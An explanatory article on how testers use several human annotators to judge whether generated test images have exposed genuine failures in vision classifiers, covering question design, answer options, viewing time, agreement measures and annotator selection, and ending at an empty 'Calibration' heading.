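# Multi-annotator protocols and inter-rater agreement for judging generated test images

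## Generated test images and why people have to judge them

In a multi-annotator protocol for generated test images, several people independently judge whether an artificial picture has exposed a real mistake in a vision system. Testers need these protocols because programs can produce hundreds of pictures on which a vision system gives an unexpected answer, but cannot determine whether the system or the picture is at fault.

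The simplest system to test this way is an image classifier. It takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits, or "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". The class with the highest score is the label it assigns. Developers usually measure a classifier on pictures held back from training, but these rarely cover everything it will be used on. Researchers have therefore written test generators, programs that produce artificial images meant to make a vision system fail. When the system's output on a generated image differs from the label the generator intended, the image is only a candidate failure until people have looked at it.

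### How a generator finds its images

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, sort generators by what they alter. Some change the pixels of an existing picture, for instance by adding noise or brightening it. Others work inside a generative model, a network that has learned to produce pictures of a certain kind. Such a model has a latent space, in which every point is a list of numbers that the model can turn into a picture, and a small step in this space may change the pose, colour or style of the whole image. A third group edits an explicit model of the scene, such as the curves of a drawn digit or the objects in a simulated room, and then renders a new picture. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), for example, rearranges luggage in rendered car interiors, then rebuilds failing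 scenes in the real world to check whether the tested system describes them in the same way.

The search itself is fairly mechanical. The latent-space generator that Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built starts from a point whose picture the classifier labels correctly. It makes 25 slightly altered copies of that point, draws the corresponding pictures, runs the classifier on each and computes

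$$\text{fitness}(x) = \text{score of the intended class} - \text{highest score of any other class}.$$

The program keeps the ten points with the lowest values, recombines and alters them to refill the population, and repeats this for up to 250 rounds. If the best value stops improving, it doubles the size of its alterations. Once a value drops below zero, another class has overtaken the intended one, and the program returns that picture as a failure.

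Both terms in the formula come from the classifier under test, and neither measures what the picture shows. The search can push the value below zero by finding a clear "5" that the classifier misreads or by changing the "5" into a "6", and you can't tell which happened from the value alone.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect software behaviour, and the difficulty of obtaining one is called the oracle problem. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues point out that decades of progress in generating test inputs did not help determine whether the outputs were correct. When nobody has written a specification that a machine can check, a person ultimately has to judge the output. A tester can check a square-root function by squaring its result. Classifiers are needed for tasks such as detecting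 pedestrians because no comparable formula determines whether an image shows one.

Generators get around this by starting from a picture, or a point in latent space, whose label is known, changing it a little, and assuming that the label still holds. For pixel changes, the usual safeguard is to cap the total size of the change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that even a small change can alter the class. Altering only 20 pixels turned a handwritten "3" into a "5". They searched for such cases deliberately, so the example doesn't show how often an ordinary generator changes the class.

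Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfect measure of distance between pictures is as hard as solving the recognition task perfectly, which the classifier under test fails to do. Such a measure would always place two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes, so anyone who had it could label a new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

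*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) describes the options for testing with a generator that makes large visual changes. The tester can limit the changes and accept some wrong labels. Avoiding wrong labels completely requires either using only changes that cannot alter the class, which leaves very little to test with, or having people label the images.

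### Validity, label preservation and realism

People can judge several things about a generated image, and much confusion comes from failing to separate them. The most basic is validity. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. A sharp photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, but the classifier will still label it as an animal because it accepts any pixel grid of the right size.

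Label preservation is stricter than validity because it requires the image to still show the class that the generator intended or that the starting image had. If the lower stroke of a "5" grows until it closes into a loop, the digit becomes a "6". The image is valid, since anybody can name the digit, but it has not kept its label, and a classifier that outputs "6" is right. An image that keeps its label is always valid, because a picture that still shows a "5" is recognisable as a digit.

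Realism is how much an image looks like a real photograph. A cartoon dog is recognisable but not realistic. A street scene can look realistic after its pedestrian has disappeared, but it is then useless as evidence that a classifier overlooks pedestrians.

Researchers disagree about whether an unrealistic image can be a fair test. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, hold that stylised or cartoon-like images are arguably not valid test inputs, even when the object in them remains identifiable. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues that an unrealistic image can be a fair test. Its example is a classifier that recognises an odd-looking palace but calls it a castle once clouds appear in the sky. That classifier is relying on the wrong features, even if the palace looks unrealistic.

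The palace argument seems sound for its purpose. It compares two equally odd pictures, so the oddness cannot explain why the answer changed. But the comparison doesn't measure how often the same defect would appear on real photographs, which the buyer of a driver-assistance system would want to know. It therefore makes sense to record realism separately rather than build it into the definition of validity. A tester can then use the cartoonish image to diagnose a fault and leave it out of an estimate of failures on the road.

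How many generated pictures pass a human check depends heavily on how the tester sets the generator. Merabishvili and colleagues studied a common adjustment that pulls each latent point $w$ towards the average point $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1.$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ applies no pull, and smaller values give more typical and less varied images. For handwritten digits that had already passed an automatic screen, annotators accepted 11 of 25 images as plausible members of their class at $\psi = 1$, 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$, and 17 of 25 at $\psi = 0.5$. With 25 images per setting, the exact ordering means little, but the rates differ enough that a tester should not assume that one configuration's acceptance rate applies to another.

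### What a candidate failure can turn out to be

A candidate failure is a genuine failure of the system if its image is valid and keeps its intended label. Otherwise, the image shows either a different class or nothing that anyone could name. Tramèr and colleagues capture these possibilities with an idealised judge that assigns each image its true class, or a "garbage class" if nobody can label it.

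A generator may intend a "5" where people see a "6" and the classifier answers "8". The classifier is wrong, but the image does not count as a failure on a "5". A tester could still use the image by relabeling it "6", the digit people see.

The difference can overturn a result. Maryam and colleagues ran their search with three kinds of generative model on pictures of house numbers and had two people judge every image on which the classifier's answer changed. They counted an image as valid only if both people agreed that it was. With the larger of two starting sizes for the alterations, the counts were:

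| Generative model | Candidate failures | Valid | Valid and label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| Generative adversarial network | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| Diffusion model | 95 | 22 | 4 |

The diffusion model ranks best of the three by candidate failures but worst by genuine ones. A tester cannot correct the candidate count by a fixed proportion, because the share of genuine failures varies between tasks. When the task was to recognise pizza, the diffusion model at the same setting produced 73 candidate failures, all of which were valid and 63 of which kept their label.

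More recent generators still have this problem. Weissl and colleagues asked people whether generated pictures of animals and everyday objects still showed the original class. People said yes for 79% of the pictures from the team's own diffusion-based method, compared with 46% and 29% for two earlier tools, although the tool with 46% covered only two of the ten classes. The team also ran its method on street scenes and reported that it made an object detector fail every time, but nobody judged those images, so the failures are unconfirmed.

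A tester who mixes up the possible outcomes makes the system look worse than it is and may prefer whichever generator damages its pictures most. A developer who then retrains the classifier on the images, using the intended labels, teaches it to call a "6" a "5". Invalid images also distort measures of how thorough a test was, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's possible internal activity that a set of tests has triggered. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports neuron coverage separately for valid and invalid images. For one classifier of house numbers, the valid images from the generator DeepXplore reached 30.7% on one version of the measure, and the invalid ones raised the total to 46.8%. A tester who looked only at the total would overestimate how much of the network's behaviour had been tested with valid images.

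The same confusion can also make a system look better than it is. Some classifiers come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter their answer. Tramèr and colleagues took one whose guarantee covered 87% of the test digits and altered digits within the permitted size until many of them looked like other digits. The classifier's answers matched people's on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but the classifier had kept its answer when the right answer changed. A test that assumes the right answer stays the same would have counted this as a success.

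### From several answers to one claim

The idea of using a crowd as the oracle predates generated images. In *CrowdOracles*, Pastore, Mariani and Fraser used a program to write tests for Java code, each recording what the code currently did. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare those records with the documentation. People who had not passed a qualification test chose the wrong answer 62% of the time. Those who had passed a short one were wrong 10% of the time on a simple, well-documented piece of code and 31% of the time on harder cases. Judging images requires no programming skill, which should help, but images come with no documentation, so annotators (the people who judge them) can rely only on what they see.

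This is why testers ask several annotators, but doing so adds steps that can each go wrong. The tester chooses a question and a panel, the set of annotators who judge the same image independently. An aggregation rule, such as majority or unanimity, then combines their answers into one verdict of accept, dismiss or undecided. The verdicts on many images support a claim about the system, for example that it overlooks pedestrians at dusk. An early error can undermine that claim, since adding annotators will not fix a misleading question. A panel commits a false acceptance when it accepts a candidate failure whose image is invalid or has changed class, and engineers then look for a fault that the image never revealed. It commits a false dismissal when it dismisses a genuine failure, which leaves the fault in the system.

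An invented example makes the steps concrete. A generator produces street images, each of which it intends to show a pedestrian, and a pedestrian classifier misses the pedestrian in 200 of them. Three annotators judge each of these 200 candidate failures without seeing one another's answers. Their votes fall as follows:

| Votes for "pedestrian" | Votes for "anything else" | Images |
|---|---|---|
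| 3 | 0 | 140 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 0 | 3 | 12 |

The annotators may well have had more than two possible answers, such as "cyclist", "an empty street" or "I cannot tell what this is". The table groups every answer as either "pedestrian" or "anything else", because only the answer "pedestrian" supports the claim that the classifier missed one. This grouping loses some information, since some of the 12 images in the last row may show a clear cyclist and others a smear of colour, and two annotators who both voted "anything else" may have seen quite different things.

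## What the annotators are asked and shown

The votes on the 200 street images depend on the text annotators read beside each picture. "Is this a recognisable street scene?", "Does this picture show a pedestrian?" and "What do you see?" can get different answers about the same blurred figure. The votes also depend on the answer options, the time allowed and the other pictures on the screen. Some of the best evidence on these choices comes from related work on labelling ordinary photographs and judging the output of image generators.

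### Judging validity or naming the class

Riccio and Tonella's study shows that a tester would lose information by asking only whether an image is valid. They ran five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations (the tool behind the palace example) work inside a generative model, and DeepJanus edits the curves of a drawn digit.

Each tool produced 100 candidate failures meant to show a handwritten "5" and 100 meant to show a "5" on a house-number plate. Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 images meant to show a pizza, because DeepJanus had no workable way to describe a photograph as curves. The 1,080 images went into 110 surveys on Mechanical Turk. Two people answered each survey, so 220 annotators took part and every image received two judgements.

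The annotators classified each image, so they did not have to decide what "valid" means. For a digit, they picked one of the ten digits or answered that the picture was not a handwritten digit (or not a house number). For a photograph, they chose between the intended class, the class the classifier had given, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects". An image counted as valid if both annotators placed it in a class and as invalid if both ruled the classes out. The researchers discarded an image if only one annotator placed it in a class. All figures in the table are percentages. The validity figures exclude the discarded images, and the last column covers only the valid ones.

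| Task | Generator | Annotators agreed | Valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 93 | 81 | 92 |
| | DLFuzz | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| | SINVAD | 96 | 100 | 58 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 94 | 99 | 54 |
| | DeepJanus | 96 | 100 | 93 |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 68 | 77 | 79 |
| | DLFuzz | 73 | 96 | 50 |
| | SINVAD | 74 | 90 | 9 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 75 | 81 | 46 |
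| | DeepJanus | 76 | 61 | 9 |
| Photographs | DeepXplore | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| | SINVAD | 50 | 60 | 83 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SINVAD's result on house numbers is the clearest reason to make annotators name the class. The two annotators agreed that 67 of its 100 images were house numbers and that 7 were not, and they disagreed on the other 26. Only about six of the 67 still showed a "5". If the annotators had been asked only about validity, SINVAD would have scored 90%, the second-best rate of the five, and a tester might have reported dozens of failures on images where the classifier could well have been right.

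The ranking also changes if you count only the images that passed the validity check and kept their label. On house numbers, DLFuzz has the highest validity rate and DeepXplore the second lowest, but DeepXplore ranks ahead on this combined count, with about 41 of its 100 images against about 35 for DLFuzz.

These figures are limited because every digit began as a "5", every photograph began as a pizza, and SINVAD's 60% on photographs is based on ten images. The agreement column also covers only validity. Two people who read the same smudge as a "1" and a "7" counted as agreeing that it was valid, although their answers suggest that nobody could label it with much confidence. A tester who has the class answers can check for such disagreements.

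### Naming the class or confirming a suggested one

Asking annotators directly whether the picture shows a pedestrian would be quicker, but it would reveal what the tester expects to find. Weissl and colleagues used a question of this kind, with the answers yes, no and unsure.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, measured how much this matters for photographs. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its makers searched the web for each class name and asked annotators which of the results contained an object of that class. The annotators never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were.

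Tsipras and colleagues repeated this question on 10,000 of the photographs. They asked it about each picture's official label and the labels that ten classifiers had suggested, about 14 labels per picture in all, and showed each pair of picture and label to nine annotators. For nearly 40% of the pictures, annotators confirmed some other label at least as often as the official one. Some pictures contained several objects, which would explain part of this, but annotators often confirmed as many as ten labels even when they saw a single object. ImageNet has 24 classes of terrier, and someone who sees a small shaggy dog and is asked whether it is a particular breed will tend to say yes.

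The researchers then showed new annotators the plausible labels side by side and told them to pick only one for each object. The number of labels that at least two people chose for the main object fell substantially. The instruction explains some of the fall, since nobody could tick five breeds for one dog. But the nine annotators could still have picked different labels from one another, so their choices must also have converged.

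The most worrying result for candidate failures is that annotators confirmed the best classifiers' predictions almost as often as the official labels, and accepted many predictions that count as mistakes under ImageNet's labels. Suppose a generated image is meant to show one breed of terrier and the classifier predicts another. A panel may say yes whether it is asked about the intended breed or the predicted one. The tester would then conclude that the classifier was wrong if the question named the intended breed, and right if it named the predicted one.

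Naming the intended label in the question probably influences annotators less for pedestrians than for terriers, because most people know what a pedestrian is. But somebody who has just read the word "pedestrian" may still answer yes to a grey upright blur at the roadside. It is safer to leave the intended label out of the question and list it only as one of several answers.

The annotators who chose from a list agreed with ImageNet's label on only about 80% of the pictures, even though the list always included that label. Some of the mismatches are ImageNet's errors, and others come from people who cannot tell the breeds apart, so a class list should not draw finer distinctions than the annotators can see.

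Asking for a single class also doesn't work when a picture shows several things. More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from at least two classes, and in 650 of these 2,156, most annotators chose something other than the official label as the main object. Someone asked for the main object in a street scene may well answer "a bus" and never mention the pedestrian beside it. For a classifier that is supposed to detect any pedestrian, annotators need to be able to tick everything they see.

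What annotators are asked and shown can change the conclusion about a system as well as the labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used a more careful procedure to collect new labels for ImageNet's validation images. Recent classifiers showed much less improvement over earlier ones on the new labels than on the original ones.

### The list of answers

A screen can easily list ten digits as answer options, but not a thousand classes. For photographs, Riccio and Tonella therefore named only the intended class and the classifier's answer, while Maryam and colleagues offered a longer list. The two-class version is easy to use, but it steers annotators towards those two classes. Someone who sees a quiche may choose "pizza" because neither option fits better.

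Testers can build a fairer list by following the procedure of Tsipras and colleagues, who pooled the five most likely labels from each of ten classifiers and had annotators check each label separately. They kept mainly the labels that at least half of the annotators confirmed. They also kept labels with less support if their meaning was very different from that of the official label, because they might belong to a second object. The final lists were short enough to read quickly. A tester who uses this method should include suggestions from sources other than the classifier under test, because otherwise the list will consist of that classifier's own likely mistakes.

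Every list of answers also needs an option for images that fit none of the others. A single "none of these" works well enough for digits, since a clear letter and a grey smear are both invalid. For the pedestrian classifier, annotators need separate options for an empty street and a smear, because the first suggests that the generator is erasing people and the second suggests that it is damaging the whole picture.

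"Cannot tell" differs from the other answers because it describes the annotator's doubt. The lists in Riccio and Tonella had no such answer, so an annotator unsure between "5" and "6" had to guess, and the guess was recorded the same way as a confident answer.

How often annotators answer "unsure" depends heavily on the format. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 40 people judge how well pictures from four image generators matched their prompts, the texts used to produce them. The study used several formats with the same four generators. In one, annotators rated the match from 1 to 5. In another, they marked each word of the prompt as matched or not, and in a third, they answered a list of questions about the picture. On prompts written to test particular skills, the share of unsure answers was 2 to 4% for the rating, 18 to 26% for the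 words and 30 to 33% for the questions. On prompts taken mostly from older collections, the rates for individual generators ranged from 4% to 44%.

The pictures cannot explain such differences, since they were the same in every format. The differences arose partly because the meaning of "unsure" varied. In the rating format it was meant for unclear prompts, while in the list of questions it also covered answers that the annotator thought subjective. Interpreting a rate of "cannot tell" as a property of a generator therefore requires knowing what the instructions said. Tying the answer to one particular doubt, such as whether the picture contains a person, helps.

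### Rating scales, realism and strict definitions

A rating can record doubt that a choice of class would hide. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, the paper in which SINVAD's developers evaluate their tool, relied on ratings for this reason. They took 100 real handwritten digits and 100 letters. For each they produced one altered version with SINVAD and two with older methods that change pixels directly, all close to the point where a classifier switches from one class to another. Annotators then rated from 1 to 5 how much each picture resembled the class it had started from and the class next to it. From the two ratings the researchers computed

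$$\text{confusion} = 5 - |r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{other}}|, \qquad \text{acceptability} = r_{\text{start}} + r_{\text{other}}.$$

A clear "7" that gets a 5 for "7" and a 1 for "9" has a confusion of 1 and an acceptability of 6. An image halfway between the two digits that gets a 3 for each has a confusion of 5 and an acceptability of 6. A smear that gets a 1 for each also has a confusion of 5, but its acceptability is only 2.

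SINVAD's version was the most confusing of the four in 55% of the comparisons for digits and 58% for letters. Its average acceptability was close to that of the real pictures, at 6.12 against 6.24 for digits and 6.55 against 6.44 for letters. Kang and colleagues treated this as a success because they wanted recognisable pictures on the border between classes. But a picture that people place halfway between "7" and "9" is poor evidence of a failure, since neither answer is clearly wrong. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, by contrast, only 58% of SINVAD's valid handwritten digits had kept their label.

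The two scores also don't distinguish a clear "4" from a smear, since both images get 1 for "7" and 1 for "9". And if half the panel is certain of a "7" and the other half of a "9", each annotator has the lowest possible confusion even though the panel is split.

Kang and colleagues used confusion as an indirect sign of realism and did not ask how realistic the pictures looked. A tester who does want to know about realism should ask about it separately, because it can easily get mixed into another question. For ImageNet, Tsipras and colleagues told annotators to select only photographs and to leave out drawings and paintings, so a "no" may mean that the picture shows no terrier or that it shows a painted one. With generated images, many of which look slightly artificial, the tester could not tell whether a "no" meant that the image no longer showed the labelled object or that its textures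 looked odd.

Realism is a matter of degree, so a scale is the natural format, but its points need descriptions. Wiles and colleagues note that it is unclear exactly what a 2 out of 5 means. On their own prompts, annotators agreed less about the ratings (0.56 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about single words (0.67 to 0.72) or the list of questions (0.70 to 0.75). On the older prompts, however, they agreed more about the ratings than about the questions for two of the four generators. The format also changed which generator came last on those prompts, from Imagen with the ratings to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the questions.

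*Image-Space Rule Discovery* (Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka, 2026) gave image-editing programs worksheets to solve by drawing on them, for instance by marking the point where two lines cross. Three annotators judged the same 440 results under a strict and a loose definition of success, both written down in advance. Under the strict definition, they were unanimous on 95.5% of the results, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.894. Under the loose one, they were unanimous on 88.9%, and kappa was 0.783. Because the annotators and images were the same, the difference in agreement has to come from the definition.

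That doesn't make the strict verdicts more correct. Annotators could apply a strict rule such as "Reject anything that is not a photograph" with little argument, but it would throw out valid images. The result suggests that borderline cases need a ruling before judging starts. In the pedestrian example, somebody has to decide whether a person pushing a bicycle counts, and the decision should match the one used for the classifier's training labels. Otherwise the panel may report failures that are only differences of definition.

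### One image or two, and the other images around it

A tester could show annotators the original image next to the altered version and ask whether both show the same thing. This makes small changes easy to spot, but it also reveals the intended label. After seeing a sharp pedestrian in the original, most people will find the same pedestrian in a murky altered version. Some generators that work in latent space have no original photograph to show, because their starting image is itself artificial.

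There is little direct evidence on such pairs, but Wiles and colleagues tested a side-by-side format in which annotators saw pictures from two generators and chose the one that fitted the prompt better. Agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 and stayed below 0.5 in 6 of 12 comparisons, lower than for most of the single-picture formats. However, choosing the better picture is harder when both are about equally good, and that difficulty doesn't arise when annotators decide whether a pedestrian is still there. The result is therefore only a reason not to assume that pairs are more reliable.

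Even when annotators judge single images, they see each one alongside others. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) repeated an earlier team's measurement of how often people confirm ImageNet's labels, using the same question and almost the same screen, a grid of 48 pictures. On average, annotators confirmed the official label 85% of the time, compared with 71% in the earlier study.

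The wording was identical, but Engstrom and colleagues changed several other things. They admitted only people with a good record on earlier tasks, paid them about twice as much and shuffled the pictures for each person. Each grid also contained ten ImageNet pictures instead of three, so more of its pictures obviously fitted the label. The researchers suspect that this mix accounts for some of the difference, but they made all the changes at once, so it's impossible to tell how much. Screening the annotators may well have mattered more.

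A gap of 14 points with the same wording is large compared with many differences between test generators, so acceptance rates from separate surveys are hard to compare even when the question is the same. Riccio and Tonella avoided this problem by putting images from every generator into each survey. The pedestrian example also needs street scenes without pedestrians, because all 200 of its images are meant to contain one. Annotators who saw only those images would soon learn the usual answer and might stop looking carefully.

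### How long the annotators may look

In the studies described so far, people could view each image for as long as they liked. Kang and colleagues recorded averages of 6 to 7 seconds per image. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, limited viewing to a fifth of a second.

One study tested how much a picture can deteriorate before people stop recognising what is in it, so that vision systems could be held to the same tolerance. The researchers altered ImageNet photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and lower contrast, with severity ranging from barely noticeable to severe. Each annotator saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a screen of random noise to limit further processing of the image in the brain, and had to choose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph, because someone who had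 seen the clear car might have recognised the frosted one from memory.

For each kind of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged every picture. This produced 40,000 answers on altered pictures and 40,000 on originals. About 2,000 people took part, including those in a smaller experiment with low-resolution pictures.

To put all eight kinds of change on one scale, Hu and colleagues defined the visual change between an original $x$ and its altered version $x'$ as

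$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the picture,}\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the altered picture is as good as the original and approaches 0 as information is lost. The researchers sorted the pairs by $\Delta_v$, divided the scale into equal intervals and calculated how often people were right in each. After smoothing the curve, they used a statistical test to find the point at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. The range that people tolerate extends up to that point. The comparison is fair because people saw both the originals and the altered pictures for only 200 milliseconds.

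They estimated a second range from consistency, meaning how often an altered picture received the same answer as its original. Since no annotator saw both, this compares different people's answers. Even nearly identical pictures do not always get the same answer at such speed, so they used the consistency on the 5% of pairs with the smallest changes as the baseline.

For frost, accuracy held until the visual change reached 0.84, and consistency held until 0.91. For contrast, the limits were 0.77 for accuracy and 0.28 for consistency, so the choice between the two can matter a great deal. The limits also depend on the kind of picture. With JPEG compression, accuracy held until 0.94 on the ImageNet photographs but only until 0.60 on the small, low-resolution pictures.

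The researchers then required classifiers to do as well on pictures altered within the tolerated range as on unaltered or barely altered ones. None of the 13 classifiers they tested met this requirement with 95% confidence.

Unlike a panel that judges each candidate failure, these annotators judge a sample once, and a program can then test a classifier on any number of new pictures from the same source. However, the range describes averages. A particular frosted car may be unrecognisable even though its visual change lies below the limit, and the classifier's mistake on it would still count. A test that finds no significant drop also does not show that there was none, particularly when an interval contains few pictures. And because the annotators had to choose between "car" and "not car", somebody who had seen nothing still had an even chance of being right.

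The time limit changes what the answers mean. People who see a picture for 200 milliseconds, with a noise mask, report what they recognise at a glance, whereas unlimited time lets them search the picture, compare its parts and perhaps reason that a dark shape must be a leg. Hu and colleagues chose the limit to make the comparison with machines fairer, since an image classifier does not re-examine a picture before classifying it.

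Unlimited viewing time is better for deciding whether a candidate failure is genuine. Most people might miss a small, distant pedestrian in 200 milliseconds, but the pedestrian is still there. With a time limit, annotators would wrongly dismiss such failures, which may be the ones where a driver needs help. A limit is useful for supporting the stronger claim that the system missed something anyone would have noticed immediately. Even then, a 200-millisecond view only approximates driving, where people watch a moving scene for much longer.

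Response times may help to compare large batches of images, but a slow answer is weak evidence that a single image is doubtful. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people took 7.2 seconds on average to judge SINVAD's digits and 6.1 seconds to judge real ones. The difference between SINVAD and the closest competing method was tiny compared with the variation between answers, and for letters it was not statistically significant.

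### A question for the pedestrian images

For the 200 street images, the annotators could see one picture at a time with this question:

> **What do you see in this picture? Tick every answer that applies.**
>
> - A pedestrian (anyone on foot, including someone pushing a bicycle)
> - A cyclist or motorcyclist
> - A person inside a vehicle
> - A street with nobody in it
> - A street, but I cannot tell whether anyone is in it
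> - Something other than a street
> - Nothing I can recognise

The question does not mention pedestrians, because people too readily confirm a label suggested to them. The word has to appear among the answers, but it is listed with the things most easily confused with a pedestrian, so annotators have to distinguish between them. They can tick several answers because a street may contain both a cyclist and a pedestrian. The words in brackets clarify how to label the most likely borderline case.

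A tick beside "A pedestrian" counts as a vote for "pedestrian", and any response without it counts as "anything else". The remaining answers explain those other votes. A street with nobody in it, or with only a cyclist, is a valid image that no longer matches its label. The last two answers describe invalid images. "I cannot tell whether anyone is in it" lets an annotator express doubt about the figure without faulting the whole picture. The tester could then see whether the generator had removed the person or ruined the scene in the 12 images that received no votes for "pedestrian".

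An annotator who ticks "A pedestrian" should then click on the person. Two annotators who tick it for the same picture may have seen different people, or one may have mistaken a signpost for a person. Comparing their clicks shows when this has happened, and each click adds only a second or two of work.

Annotators judge realism last, on a new screen, when they can no longer change their earlier answers. The question is "Could this be a photograph?", and the possible answers are "yes", "mostly, but parts of it look wrong" and "clearly not". If this question came first, it might lead people to reject a recognisable pedestrian because the pavement looks odd. The answer does not affect the verdict.

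Annotators don't see the original picture or the classifier's output. They view the 200 images in random order, mixed with other street scenes, some of which have no pedestrians, and they have no time limit. If the developer also wants to claim that anyone would have spotted these pedestrians at a glance, a separate panel has to judge the images after seeing each for 200 milliseconds, because people who have already studied an image can't give a first-glance judgment of it.

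## Choosing, training and checking the annotators

Almost anybody can see whether someone in the street images is standing at a kerb, so the panel could consist of strangers from an online marketplace. Judging other test images takes more knowledge. If a generator adds snow to a photograph of a power line, a stranger can tell whether the result still looks like a power line, but probably can't tell whether a crack in one of the insulators, the parts that hold the wires away from the pole, is still there.

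### Strangers, trained annotators and specialists

Crowd annotators do small paid tasks online. A tester can recruit many of them quickly, and they have no stake in the result. But they spend only a few minutes on the instructions, so the task has to rely on what they already know. Trained lay annotators spend hours learning written criteria and can apply finer rules, such as how much of a person has to be visible. An afternoon of training is still too short for them to learn to recognise every kind of insulator damage.

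Specialists can recognise such damage, but they are scarce, and their knowledge can be a drawback. An engineer who has studied thousands of dashboard recordings may recognise a few dark pixels as a pedestrian when no driver would. This helps in judging whether the image contains a pedestrian, but not if the developer wants to claim that anyone would have seen one.

Sun, Brown and colleagues compared a crowd with specialists on a software task in *Mining Specifications from Documentation Using a Crowd*. They asked 198 people on Mechanical Turk whether rules about Java code were true, such as that one command must always come before another. The annotators could read the documentation and saw an automated tool's answer. The majority answer of up to five annotators was correct for 98.0% of the rules in one code library, 98.5% in another and 93.5% in a third. Three experts who voted without discussion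 reached 98.4%, 98.7% and 100%.

These figures make the crowd look better than it was, because at least nine in ten of the rules were false in every library, so answering "false" every time would have been at least 90% accurate. In the library where the crowd was 93.5% accurate, it identified only 54% of the true rules. The comparison also favours the experts, because the same three people produced the reference answers after discussing their disagreements.

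The annotators who knew Java well were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't, perhaps because everyone had worked through examples beforehand and had the documentation at hand. Short training can apparently make up for missing knowledge when everything needed for the answer is on the screen. It may not be enough for judging a photograph of a snowy insulator, because the photograph doesn't come with an explanation of what a crack looks like.

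### Lay annotators and experts in sequence

A protocol can use lay annotators to judge what they can see and specialists to judge the rest. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, did this to build a data set for HiL-TV, a tool that learns to recognise invalid images and refers uncertain cases to a person. Their industrial partner, SmartInside AI, sells systems that detect defects in power equipment. It had photographs from South Korea and wanted to test its system for Canadian weather.

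The company started with 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles. It used an image-editing model to produce nine versions of each, one each for light, moderate and heavy rain, fog and snow. This gave 7,623 altered images.

Two annotators from outside the research team then used written criteria to identify invalid images. They had to reject an image if it had lost a key structural part of the equipment, or if it was badly distorted or blurred, with damaged textures, extreme colours or unnatural lighting. They also had to reject it if the model had invented objects or changed the scene in a way that made no sense. One rejected image had large snowflakes across the picture, and in another a white-out hid the equipment.

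The annotators first trained for about three hours on how to apply these criteria. They then worked independently, using a program that showed each altered image next to its original. If they found no reason to reject an image, they marked it "ok", which meant only that it could go on to the experts.

The two annotators' chance-corrected agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69. Ghobari and colleagues discarded the images on which the annotators disagreed, which they put at about 13% of the total. The final data set has 6,493 images, nearly 15% fewer than the original, and they don't explain the small difference between the two percentages.

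Finally, experts at the company examined every image that the annotators had marked "ok". If the original showed a cracked insulator, the altered version had to show the crack too. If the original showed no defect, the altered version must not appear to show one. Images that failed this check were counted as invalid. This left 54.2% of the 6,493 images, or about 3,500, as valid.

The sequence saves the experts from looking at thousands of ruined pictures. It is hard to tell how much the experts added, because Ghobari and colleagues report only the final share of valid images, not how many "ok" images the experts rejected. A tester who copies the protocol should record that number, since it measures how wrong the lay verdicts would have been on their own. Ghobari and colleagues also give no agreement figure for the experts, so a reader can't tell whether another specialist would have seen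 the same cracks.

The sequence also corrects errors in one direction only, because the experts never examined the images that both annotators had rejected, and some of these may have been usable. An image with unnatural lighting can still show a crack clearly, and it would be a real failure if the company's system missed it. The criteria mix realism with validity, so wrongful rejections seem likely. Having the experts review a random sample of the rejected images would show how common they are. The experts could also review the discarded images, which are probably harder to judge than average because two trained people disagreed about them.

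Showing annotators the original image reveals the intended label, but there is little alternative for the insulators, because annotators cannot check that a crack has survived without knowing it was there.

### Calibration

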